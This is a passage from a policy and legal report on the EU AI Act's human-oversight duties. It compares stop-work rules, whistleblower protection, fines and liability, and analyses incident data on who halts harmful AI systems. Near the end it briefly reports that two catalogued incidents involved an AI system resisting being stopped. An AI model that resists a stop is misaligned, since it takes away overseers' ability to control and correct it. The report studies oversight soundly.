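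Article 26 also places no duty on individuals. A recruiter who notices bias does not have to report it under the Act, and the employer may claim that it never knew. That claim would be harder to sustain if appointed overseers had a personal duty to report, as aviation staff do. But if employers could punish staff for what their reports revealed, an overseer who had approved fifty wrong rankings before noticing the fault would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Lawmakers should therefore add a personal duty only together with just culture protection and a simple way to report.

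Rules like those in the other regimes could also fill smaller gaps. Device law requires manufacturers to look for unusual trends and to publish safety notices. The trading rules require an algorithm to switch itself off at a preset limit and a designated employee to restart it. Deployers can adopt similar limits and restart rules in their own procedures, but they cannot create a public warning system alone.

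In other respects, Article 26 requires more of the organisation that uses the technology. The organisation must both suspend use and inform the authority, even if no one has been harmed yet. Neither the EU nor the US reporting rules for medical devices require a hospital to do this. The trading rules require firms to have a kill function but let them decide when to use it. M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using AI, but mainly when they fail to follow the prescribed practices.

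The Act also treats violations of fundamental rights as reportable harm, whereas device and aviation law concentrate on physical safety and DORA on the security of IT systems. Those laws were not written for a CV-screening tool that unfairly rejects women while working as its developers intended.

Of the three fields, only aviation gives a specific person at the scene, the pilot in command, the power to halt operations. Article 26 gives no such power to the recruiter, nurse or dispatcher who first sees the danger.

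## Workplace rules that let a worker stop the work

Workplace safety law gives individual workers some of the power that Article 26 leaves to their employer. Employees in the EU may leave a dangerous workplace, and sometimes act to end the danger, without being penalized at work. US offshore drilling rules go further and let anyone on a rig halt an operation. But lawmakers wrote most of these rules for physical danger, so they help a nurse using a faulty AI system more than a recruiter using one. Workers who have the power to stop work also often do not use it.

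### Leaving danger and acting against it

The *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), known as the Framework Directive (89/391), is the European Union's general law on safety at work. Member states put it into effect through national laws. Under Article 8, employers may not put workers at any disadvantage for leaving their workstation because of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger". For example, staff can leave if a warehouse robot starts swinging its arm across an aisle. While the danger lasts, an employer may ask them to resume work only in exceptional cases and for well-supported reasons.

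Article 8(5) is more useful for AI oversight. It requires employers to ensure that workers who cannot contact their immediate superior can take appropriate steps against serious and imminent danger to themselves or "other persons". Which steps are appropriate depends on the worker's knowledge and the technical means available. Workers must not suffer any disadvantage for acting unless they were careless or negligent.

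It is debatable whether "other persons" includes a patient. The directive's stated object is the safety and health of workers, so an employer could argue that the phrase means colleagues. But Article 8(1), on first aid and evacuation, refers to "other persons present", while Article 8(5) leaves out "present", which suggests that Article 8(5) covers a wider group. The employer's reading would also let a nurse act to save a colleague from a faulty machine but not the patient attached to it, which would be strange.

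On the wider reading of Article 8(5), a dispatcher who sees emergency-call software downgrading heart attacks at night and cannot reach a supervisor may go back to ranking calls by hand, even if the employer requires staff to ask before stopping the software. Article 8(5) no longer applies if the supervisor answers the phone and tells the dispatcher to keep using the software.

The right to stop work also doesn't cover a CV tool that unfairly rejects women, because the danger must concern safety. Benefits software is a harder case, since someone who wrongly loses their income may eventually fall ill, but a court would probably not call that danger imminent.

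Article 13 also requires each worker to immediately tell their employer, or the colleagues responsible for safety, about any situation they reasonably consider a serious and immediate danger to safety and health. It requires workers to take care of other people affected by their acts or omissions, so the reporting duty plausibly covers dangers to patients. Hospital staff may therefore already have to report dangerous software to their employer, even though Article 26 of the AI Act places no such duty on them.

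Article 7 of the directive also offers a model for the overseer's job. Employers must designate enough workers to deal with safety risks, given the size and hazards of the business. They must also give these workers adequate time and not disadvantage them for doing the job. Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to give overseers "necessary support" but does not expressly require any of these protections.

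### Protection for overseers on work platforms

The Framework Directive protects employees and trainees, so it does little for the self-employed. Many of the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo count as self-employed, at least on paper. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, regulates the software that assigns their work, rates them and suspends their accounts. Article 10 gives the people who oversee that software more explicit rights than the AI Act does:

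| | Platform Work Directive, Article 10(2) | AI Act, Article 26(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must appoint overseers | Digital labour platforms | Deployers of high-risk systems |
| How many | "Sufficient human resources" for effective oversight | No express requirement |
| Competence and training | Whatever the function requires | Whatever is "necessary" |
| Authority | Whatever the function requires, including power to override automated decisions | Whatever is "necessary", with no specific power listed |
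| Support | No express requirement beyond sufficient staffing | "Necessary support" |
| Protection | Against dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment | None |
| Legal effect | Through national law | Direct, from December 2027 at the earliest |

The Platform Work Directive explicitly gives overseers the power to override and protects those who use it. Under the AI Act, readers have to infer that power from the overseer's role and the design rules in Article 14. Annex III of the AI Act covers many systems that assign tasks or evaluate workers, so some overseers at platforms will eventually benefit from both laws. The supermarket chain's recruiters will have only the AI Act, although they may face the same pressure to accept the software's recommendations.

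Even the Platform Work Directive does not give overseers the power to switch a system off. If oversight reveals a high risk of discrimination, or a decision that infringed someone's rights, Article 10(3) requires the platform to take the necessary steps, which may include discontinuing the system. Article 10(2) protects overseers when they do their job, which clearly includes reversing fifty account suspensions but might not include disabling the whole system without permission.

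Overseers may also struggle to prove why they lost their jobs. Under Article 23, once someone establishes facts that suggest retaliation, the platform must prove it dismissed them for another reason. But this rule covers "persons performing platform work", such as drivers and couriers. An overseer in the platform's office would have to rely on national law for similar protection.

The directive requires a human being to make the most serious decisions, those to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, rather than relying on someone to intervene. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) illustrates the need for this with a survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined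 Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

Software can also automatically punish people for stopping work. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that reduced riders' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. An employer that rates its recruiters by how many applications they process could similarly discourage them from pausing a CV tool.

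### Most countries missed the deadline

Member states had to put the Platform Work Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026) reported for EUobserver, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, that all but four missed the deadline. Haász (2026) listed the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, a Hungarian summary of the same report. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive.

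Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by 1 December. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) note in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had called on the German government to present a bill in time.

The Commission urged countries to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). If they do not, it can take them to the Court of Justice, which fined Spain €6.8 million, plus €19,700 a day, for its delay in implementing a directive on work-life balance.

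Article 10(2) gives an overseer little protection in a country that is late in putting the directive into national law, because a directive does not normally bind a private company by itself. If a platform in Berlin dismisses an overseer for reversing too many suspensions, she cannot rely on the article directly against her employer. German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot rewrite that law.

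### Stop buttons on machines

EU law has long required physical machinery to have a stop that anyone within reach can use. The new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Annex III of the regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines, except hand-held tools and machines where it would not reduce the risk. The control must be easy to see and quick to reach, and it must stop the dangerous process as fast as possible without creating new risks.

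Once someone presses the emergency stop button, the stop command stays in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must only permit a restart, not cause one. The regulation does not specify who may restart the machine, so employers have to decide. It does require the manufacturer's instructions to explain what to do after an accident or breakdown and, where necessary, how to train operators. A separate directive on work equipment, 2009/104, requires employers to train the staff who use it.

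AI requirements for machinery will follow by August 2028, and until then the regulation's general safety requirements apply to machines that contain AI. Designers of office software could copy the separation between releasing a stop control and restarting the machine. For example, if a recruiter halts a CV tool, logging in the next morning should not restart it.

### Stop-work authority on offshore rigs

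On the US outer continental shelf, workers can stop whole operations as well as machines. Under 30 CFR 250.1930, each operator's procedures must give "all personnel" the authority and responsibility to stop work when there is an imminent risk, or to decline a task, without fear of reprisal. This is called stop-work authority. An imminent risk is anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm.

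Anyone who receives a notice to stop must comply immediately. The person in charge of the job must make sure that it stops in a safe and orderly way, so a roustabout who calls for a stop does not need to know how to shut down a well. Work may resume only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that there is no danger or that it has passed. The operator must record that decision in writing as soon as practicable.

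Training starts at orientation for everyone who will work offshore, and staff review the procedures at every safety meeting. Operators must include stop-work authority in every job safety analysis, a written breakdown of a task and its hazards. They must also keep training records for two years. The regulator can impose civil penalties on operators whose safety programmes fall short.

The same division between stopping and restarting would suit AI oversight, as would the obligation on everyone else to comply with a stop. Halting a biased CV-screening tool achieves little if colleagues keep using the rankings they already have.

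### Why nobody stopped the Deepwater Horizon

The regulator introduced this rule in 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster showed that a stop-work policy may achieve little. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people, even though its owner, Transocean, already had a policy that let anyone aboard stop unsafe work.

On the day of the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the crew tested whether the cement in the well was keeping oil and gas out. Each time they released the pressure in the drill pipe, it rose again, which suggested a leak. The presidential commission on the disaster found in 2011 that the crew and BP's managers on the rig had explained the reading away and accepted a better result from a different pipe. They had no standard procedure for interpreting the test, and BP did not require them to consult engineers on shore about confusing results.

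A separate investigation by the offshore regulator concluded that the failure to stop work after several warnings had contributed to the blowout. Fear may have been one reason. In a survey a few weeks before the blowout, 46% of participating crew members said that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. But the commission's account suggests that people on the rig had largely persuaded themselves that the well was sound, in which case protection from reprisals would have done little to make them stop work.

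After the explosions began, it was unclear who was in command. According to the US Coast Guard, the captain asked another manager for permission to disconnect the rig from the well, although command should have passed to the captain in an emergency. The disconnect system then failed, so the confusion may have made no difference. The 2013 rules now require everyone to know who holds ultimate work authority at all times, including when it passes to someone else. A hospital that changes managers every evening also needs to be clear about who can approve a restart of its software.

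### Why employees stay silent

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The most common reason was fear that others would think badly of them. A law against dismissal does not remove that fear, because workers cannot sue over being seen as difficult.

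Workers seem to find it easier to refuse an order when they understand the task and can consult colleagues. In an experiment published by Hofling and colleagues in 1966, an unknown "doctor" telephoned 22 nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one were about to give it when the researchers intervened. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson tried a similar order with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to other staff. Only two of 18 were ready to comply. These studies are small and old, but they suggest that an overseer who understands the system and has a colleague to ask is more likely to resist a bad instruction.

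Giving everyone the power can also mean that nobody feels responsible for using it. In 1968 the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but someone reported it in only 38% of the groups of three. Something similar may have happened at the escalator near Boston. According to Perez, two riders briefly tried to free the trapped man before walking on, and nobody called for help for about twenty minutes.

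An employer can let all its staff stop a system and still make one person on each shift responsible for doing so. That person should not be someone whose targets are harder to meet when the system is off.

### How Toyota made stopping routine

Stopping the line is an ordinary part of the job in Toyota's factories. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, or presses a button in newer plants, to call the team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work area. If the leader has dealt with the problem by then, they cancel the alert. Otherwise, that section of the line stops.

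A 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Kentucky reported that each worker pulled the cord to call for help nearly a dozen times per shift on average. Typically, only one of those pulls stopped the line. Help usually arrived before a stoppage became necessary, so a worker could raise a doubt without being sure that it justified stopping the line.

Toyota also made pulling the cord an obligation. In 1984 it opened a joint venture with General Motors in California and recruited most of the workers from a closed GM plant with a history of bad labour relations. John Shook, who worked on the project for Toyota, recalled in 2010 that GM managers were surprised that Toyota would give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that the workers would have a duty to stop it whenever they found a problem. Quality improved quickly, but the venture also changed training,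 management and job security, so the improvement can't be attributed to the cord alone.

An employer could build a similar alert into a CV tool. A recruiter who doubted a ranking would press a button, and the tool would hold back that batch of rejections and call a specialist. If the specialist did not resolve the doubt within two hours, the tool would pause. At 6,000 applications in a 40-hour week, a two-hour pause would delay about 300 of them, which is a small disruption for the chance to check a possible fault. The same design would be unsafe for a surgical robot, which may have to stop at once.

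Managers should not treat a rise in alerts as a failure. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that the better-led units reported more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to discuss mistakes. If the recruiters at one branch never press the button, the chain should find out why before treating that as a good result.

### When nobody can see the danger

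The comparison with factories and rigs is weakest where harm appears only in statistics. A Toyota worker can see a badly fitted door, but a recruiter cannot see bias in any one rejection, and no rejection would meet a test of "imminent danger" on its own. The harm also falls on applicants, so the recruiter has less at stake than the people on the Deepwater Horizon, who carried on even though they were risking their own lives.

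Staff can't see bias in a hiring tool the way they can see a physical danger, so they need a numerical limit. An employer could show its recruiters the weekly rejection rates for men and women with similar experience, and agree in advance that anyone may halt the tool if the gap exceeds a set figure. Staff would then know when to act, and they would be protected because they could point to the figure rather than defend a personal judgement. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon had no such standard for their pressure test.

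Perez's analysis of 1,213 incidents of AI harm found no stop in about 80% of them. Two language models coded the incidents independently. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to act. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly technical. On this evidence, a clear rule about who may stop a CV-screening tool would help more than a better stop button.

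### Telling and consulting the workforce

Staff can help write a stop-work rule if they hear about the system early enough. Under Article 26(7) of the AI Act, employers must inform workers' representatives and affected workers before they use a high-risk system at the workplace. This duty will start to apply at the same time as the rest of Article 26. It does not give staff a right to comment on or object to the system.

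Article 26(7) may not cover the people who operate the system. In the European Commission's text, the employer must tell workers that "they will be subject to the use" of the system. If the supermarket chain screens only outside applicants, its recruiters use the tool but are arguably not subject to it. The chain would have to inform the applicants under Article 26(11), but it could claim that Article 26(7) did not require it to inform the recruiters.

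Other EU laws give workers more say. The Framework Directive requires employers to consult workers about the safety and health consequences of new technology, and to train them when introducing it. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to introduce automated systems or change them substantially. The representatives may choose an expert to help them where necessary, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's costs if they are proportionate.

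Works councils, which a company's employees elect to represent them, can have stronger powers under national law. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A CV tool that logs which recruiter overrode which ranking would normally fall under this rule. Since 2021, German law has also treated outside expertise as necessary whenever a works council must assess AI to do its work.

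A works council could use this position to negotiate who may halt the tool, what gap in rejection rates justifies a halt, and who approves the restart. It could also stop managers from using the override logs to rate recruiters, which would give recruiters one less reason to approve every ranking. But many smaller companies have no works council, and the applicants a biased tool rejects have no vote in one.

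## What happens to the person who halts or reports

An employee without a works council may have to act alone. Suppose a recruiter at the supermarket chain uses a CV-sorting tool that Article 26 covers, and she notices that it rejects far more women than men with similar experience. She stops it and emails the personnel director, who switches it back on that afternoon. Three months later, the chain does not renew her contract. EU law protects her fairly well for sending the email, but very little for stopping the tool.

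### Who has protection

Article 87 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), to people who report infringements of the Act. The directive sets minimum standards that each EU country puts into its own law. Article 87 did not add the AI Act to the directive's annex of covered laws, so a country that copied the annex into its own statute may need to update that statute.

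The protection took effect before most of the duties it supports. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission clarified that the directive would automatically cover reports of AI Act infringements only from 2 August 2026. An employee can now report a banned practice, such as emotion recognition at work, with the directive's protection. But Article 26 will not apply to employers until December 2027 at the earliest, so an employee who reports a dangerous high-risk system before then may need to rely on another law that the directive covers, such as product safety or data protection law.

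The directive protects employees, civil servants, the self-employed, trainees, volunteers and people who work for contractors or suppliers. The recruiter would qualify even if an agency employed her, and so would an engineer at the software company. Protection continues after someone leaves a job and also covers people who learn of a breach while applying for one. An applicant could therefore qualify if she discovered the bias during recruitment and the chain blacklisted her for reporting it.

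To be protected, the person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and that the directive covered it. Under the directive's recitals, an honest mistake does not remove protection and the person's motives are irrelevant, so a recruiter who dislikes the director has the same protection as any other. EU countries must penalise people who knowingly report false information.

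### Where to report

The directive provides three channels:

| Channel | When someone can use it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | At any time. Companies with 50 or more workers must have a channel, as must public bodies, though countries may exempt small ones | Acknowledgement within 7 days and feedback within 3 months after that |
| External, to a national authority | At any time, without reporting internally first | Acknowledgement normally within 7 days and feedback within 3 months, or 6 in justified cases |
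| Public, such as the press or social media | If an external report brought no appropriate action in time, the public faces imminent or manifest danger, or reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve little | None required |

These time limits suit a fraud investigation better than a dangerous malfunction. A dispatcher who sees software downgrading heart attack calls needs an answer in minutes. The danger would probably justify going public immediately, but the directive leaves medical confidentiality rules in place, so the dispatcher should not publish patients' records.

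It is less clear whether an email to a manager counts as an internal report. Article 5 defines internal reporting as any oral or written communication of information on breaches within the organisation. But Article 6 protects internal reports made "in accordance with Article 7", which refers to the formal channels. The recruiter can avoid the problem by copying her email to the formal channel.

The AI Office also has a reporting tool. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, the tool is for people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models, or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. They can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and tells the person within 14 whether it can handle the case, according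 to eucrim.

The recruiter will usually need to report to the national authority instead, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) leaves most deployers under national supervision. If the software company built the CV tool on its own general-purpose model, she might have to report the company's failings to the AI Office and the chain's failings to the national authority. If she reports to the wrong national authority, the directive requires that authority to forward the report and tell her.

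Anyone can also complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 of the AI Act, even without a work connection. The whistleblower channel is the better choice for an employee who fears retaliation, because the AI Office's separate complaints tool does not accept anonymous complaints, as Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains.

### Who has to prove retaliation

The directive bans dismissal, demotion, withheld promotion, poor references and many other forms of retaliation. It also covers failure to renew a temporary contract, which is what happened to the recruiter.

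Under Article 21(5), she must establish that she made a report and suffered a detriment, but she does not have to prove why the chain let her go. The court then presumes that the detriment was retaliation, and the chain must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". It might do so by showing that it closed her branch and let every temporary recruiter go. If it renewed everyone else's contract, it will have to show another reason for not renewing hers.

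National law must offer full compensation and, where appropriate, temporary relief while the case continues. The chain cannot avoid these rights through a clause in her contract. It also cannot successfully sue her for revealing the vendor's trade secrets if she reasonably believed she had to reveal them to expose the breach.

The directive bans ostracism, but the recruiter would struggle to prove in court that her email was the reason colleagues stopped inviting her to meetings. Even if she won compensation, she might have difficulty finding another job in the same industry.

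### When nobody has broken a rule

An AI system can develop a dangerous fault without anyone breaking the law. Suppose scan-reading software starts to miss more tumours after a hospital buys a new scanner. The provider may have met every design requirement, and the hospital may have monitored the software as instructed. If a radiologist reports the missed tumours, the hospital could argue that she has reported a danger but not a breach.

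That argument should usually fail, because the radiologist needs only a reasonable belief. The directive covers potential breaches that are very likely to occur, and its recitals extend protection to people who raise reasonable suspicions without proof. Few radiologists could tell whether a rising miss rate breaches the AI Act's accuracy requirements. If someone in her position could reasonably think it does, she should be protected even if a lawyer later concludes that nobody broke the law.

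Article 26(5) also turns many faults into breaches, because a hospital infringes the Act if it keeps using software it should have suspended. A radiologist who writes that the hospital knows about the missed tumours and is still using the software is clearly reporting a suspected infringement.

A radiologist's first warning is harder to protect because, if she reports the problem immediately and trusts the hospital to deal with it, she may not believe that anyone has broken the law or is about to. A second email, sent after the hospital has ignored the first, would be safer for her. The first warning could prevent the most harm, yet it has the weakest protection. Countries may extend their laws to cover such warnings, and employers can promise in their own policies to protect any honest safety concern. Until they do, the radiologist should name the legal duty that she thinks someone may be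 breaching.

### Halting is not reporting

The other gap remains even if the person's belief is reasonable. The directive defines a report as an "oral or written communication", so stopping a tool or refusing to use it is not a report. Article 21(4) leaves other laws to govern acts that are not necessary for revealing a breach. The chain could claim that it dismissed the recruiter for halting recruitment without permission, not for her email. The recitals expressly allow employers to make decisions that were not prompted by a report.

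But because the recruiter also sent an email, the chain has to prove that the halt was its real reason and that the reason was justified. This would be difficult if the instructions for use let overseers stop the tool, or if Article 26(5) required the chain to suspend it that day. A court might be less sympathetic to the recruiter if they were not an overseer and had ignored a clear instruction to call a specialist first.

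This presumption does not protect a recruiter who stops the tool without telling anyone. Workplace safety law protects some people who act against physical danger, and the Platform Work Directive protects overseers at platforms, but neither covers her. Anyone who halts a system should therefore report the reason in writing at the same time.

Lawmakers could close the gap by adding a sentence to Article 26 that bans retaliation against an overseer who stops a system on reasonable grounds. Requiring reasonable grounds mostly answers an objection employers may raise, that the ban would protect people who stop systems carelessly. A recruiter who switched off a hiring tool to avoid work, for example, would not be protected.

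### What the employer stands to lose

An employer is more likely to support an employee who halts a system if ignoring the warning would cost more than the interruption. Article 99 sets the largest penalty, and Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the article's consolidated text. For most companies, the limit for breaching Article 26 is the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, and for the slightly larger "small mid-caps", it is the lower of the two. The maximum would be €120 million for a supermarket chain with a turnover of €4 billion, and €600,000 for a small recruitment agency with a turnover of €20 million.

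The deployer pays the fine, not the employee who serves as overseer. In setting the amount, the authority considers how many people the breach affected, whether it was intentional or negligent, and whether the deployer reported it. The authority can also consider losses the deployer avoided through the breach, such as money it saved by leaving the system on.

Article 99(8) lets each country decide to what extent public bodies can be fined, so a public hospital may face a smaller fine than a private one for breaking the same rule, or no fine at all. The public hospital would still have to comply with Article 26, and its country could use warnings or other measures instead of fines.

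For most employers, the likely fine matters more than the maximum. If stopping a system costs C, and the employer expects a fine of F with probability p if it carries on, then stopping is cheaper only when:

p × F > C

Suppose the chain needs 340 hours of temporary help a week to read its applications without the tool. At €45 an hour, that costs about €61,000 over four weeks. If the fine would be €1 million, stopping is cheaper only when the chance of being fined is above about 6%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a company could find it cheaper to break the rule even when the maximum fine is very large.

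If the recruiter's email raises the chance of a fine from 2% to 20%, the expected fine rises from €20,000 to €200,000. The email also makes it harder for the chain to claim that it did not know about the bias. A manager who thinks only about costs then has a reason to stop the tool, but also to discourage employees from sending more emails like it, so protection from retaliation matters to enforcement as well as to the employee.

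Stopping the system is less attractive because the chain has to pay for temporary staff this month, while a fine for not stopping may come years later, when another manager is in charge. Employers also have no record of past fines to help them estimate the risk.

### Compensation for people who suffer harm

Compensation claims could make ignoring a warning more costly, but EU law puts most of the new pressure on the companies that make AI systems. Member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, into national law by 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software, even if they were not negligent. As Bauer notes, it also requires disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume a defect or its causal link to the harm. One of these presumptions helps claimants who would find it excessively difficult to prove their case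 because the technology is complex.

The revised directive applies to products that reach the market after that date. If a patient is injured because scan-reading software missed a fracture, the patient could claim compensation from the software's manufacturer. The manufacturer could not reduce that claim by showing that the hospital had ignored a radiologist's warning, although it might recover part of the compensation from the hospital afterwards. A hospital that uses the software is not normally liable under the directive, but it could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the product.

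The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it does not help women if a CV tool unfairly rejects them. They would have to rely on equality law, which already requires an employer to disprove discrimination once an applicant establishes facts that suggest it.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have put more pressure on deployers. Courts could have ordered users of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a user had failed to monitor or suspend a system as the AI Act required, a court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this failure caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned.

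Injured people can still sue a hospital for negligence under national law. They usually have to prove that the hospital was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury, which is difficult without access to its records. A dated email from a radiologist could be their best evidence. Some managers may therefore prefer staff to raise concerns by telephone, which leaves both the patient and the radiologist with less proof.

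### The moral crumple zone

When a system causes harm, people may also blame the employee who was supposed to be watching it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, even if they had little control over the system, and so protect the system and the company behind it.

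The best-known prosecution of this kind followed a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to records, her phone was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and was looking at work messages on another device.

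America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because it did not account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second to reduce false alarms. It had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking in self-driving mode and, a few months before the crash, had cut the staff in each car from two to one.

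The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to deal with the complacency that automation can cause. In March 2019, prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

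The news site The Information reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operation, had emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash. He warned that the cars were regularly having accidents and that some safety drivers lacked proper training.

The Tempe case fits Elish's idea only in part, because Vasquez was blamed for something she could have controlled. She had a brake pedal, a clear duty to use it and enough time to avoid the crash if she had been watching. Although only Vasquez faced criminal charges, Uber had made a lapse in attention more likely by leaving one person alone with a system that rarely required intervention, and more dangerous by limiting the car's ability to brake.

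Many AI overseers will have less control than Vasquez did. The recruiter, for example, stopped the CV tool, but the director turned it back on. If the system's log records that she was on duty but omits the director's instruction, she could look responsible for every later rejection. Keeping a copy of her email would protect her from that blame and from retaliation.

### Does personal accountability make overseers attentive?

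Defenders of personal accountability argue that an overseer who can never be blamed has little reason to pay attention. If Vasquez had faced no consequences, other safety drivers might also have watched television while on duty.

A 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick provides some support. Students carried out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who knew they would have to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of automation bias. Holding students accountable for their speed did not have this benefit.

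In an earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1998), however, telling professional pilots that they would be held accountable did not significantly reduce their errors. Pilots who already felt personally responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer mistakes. Professionals may need a sense of responsibility that an employer cannot create just by telling them they will be held accountable.

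Neither experiment tested the threat of prosecution. An overseer who fears prison might pay closer attention, but might also hide a mistake or halt a useful system at every small doubt. Aviation's just culture rules are meant to prevent these harmful reactions.

The Tempe crash suggests that regular checks would do more good than severe punishment afterwards. Uber's cars had cameras facing the driver, but the NTSB found that managers rarely reviewed the recordings. Vasquez, the driver, therefore faced little scrutiny before the crash, when her behaviour could still have been corrected. She was charged with homicide after the crash killed someone.

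Perez observes that the rules on stopping AI rarely specify who is accountable if nobody acts in time. An employer can settle this in advance in its own procedures. It could hold the recruiter responsible for doing the checks she has time for and reporting what she finds. The director who restarts the tool would have to sign for that decision and take responsibility for what the tool does next.

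## What recorded failures show about who could stop the system

No deployer has had to obey Article 26 yet, so nobody can measure how well it works. Past failures are the next best evidence, since they show how often anyone stopped a harmful system and who did so.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI. Perez used its May 2026 version, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, and set 80 aside to develop a coding scheme. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently coded the other 1,400. Using a summary and up to eight reports for each incident, they recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system (if anything), and whether stopping it would have been feasible. Perez fixed the questions before this coding began and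 settled disagreements personally or by rules set in advance.

After dropping 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, Perez had 1,213 left. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80%. The other 241 stopped in one of five ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a regulator or government | 58 | 24% |
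| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting off service | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cutoff built into the system | 32 | 13% |

These categories identify what made the stop, not who first raised the alarm, so they cannot show how often frontline staff prompted one.

The share of stops is low partly because Perez does not count a withdrawal made after the harm is complete. For example, Perez recorded no stop when a shopping mall withdrew its security robots days after one hit a small child. This rule is hard to apply consistently. Uber's suspension of road tests after the fatal Tempe crash counts as a stop, although that harm was also complete.

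### What was missing when nobody stopped the system

In 340 of the 972 cases where the system was not stopped, a way to stop it was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but the necessary authority was missing in 506 cases and the necessary technology in 126.

Perez cites COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending, as an example of missing authority. Researchers documented its errors and racial disparities, but no institution was responsible for reviewing or withdrawing it. An example of missing technology is a Tesla that drove under a white lorry trailer in 2016 because its cameras could not distinguish the trailer from a bright sky.

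Among incidents involving physical harm, technology was missing in 51 cases and authority in 13. For agentic systems, the counts were 30 and 5. Chatbots accounted for 18 of the 51 physical-harm cases, mostly through self-harm or bad medical advice. Agentic systems were more likely to be stopped (32%) than tools that only produce an output (18%). Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted.

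One coding rule contributes heavily to the overall finding about authority. Perez's scheme automatically counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, because they mainly lacked a legal duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. A hospital or employer deciding whether to suspend its own system has a different problem, so it makes sense to leave those cases out. Without those 249, authority was missing in 257 of the remaining 383 cases, or 67%. Leaving out all 331 cases in which Claude cited the rule reduces the share to 58%, so authority is still the more common gap, but by a much smaller margin.

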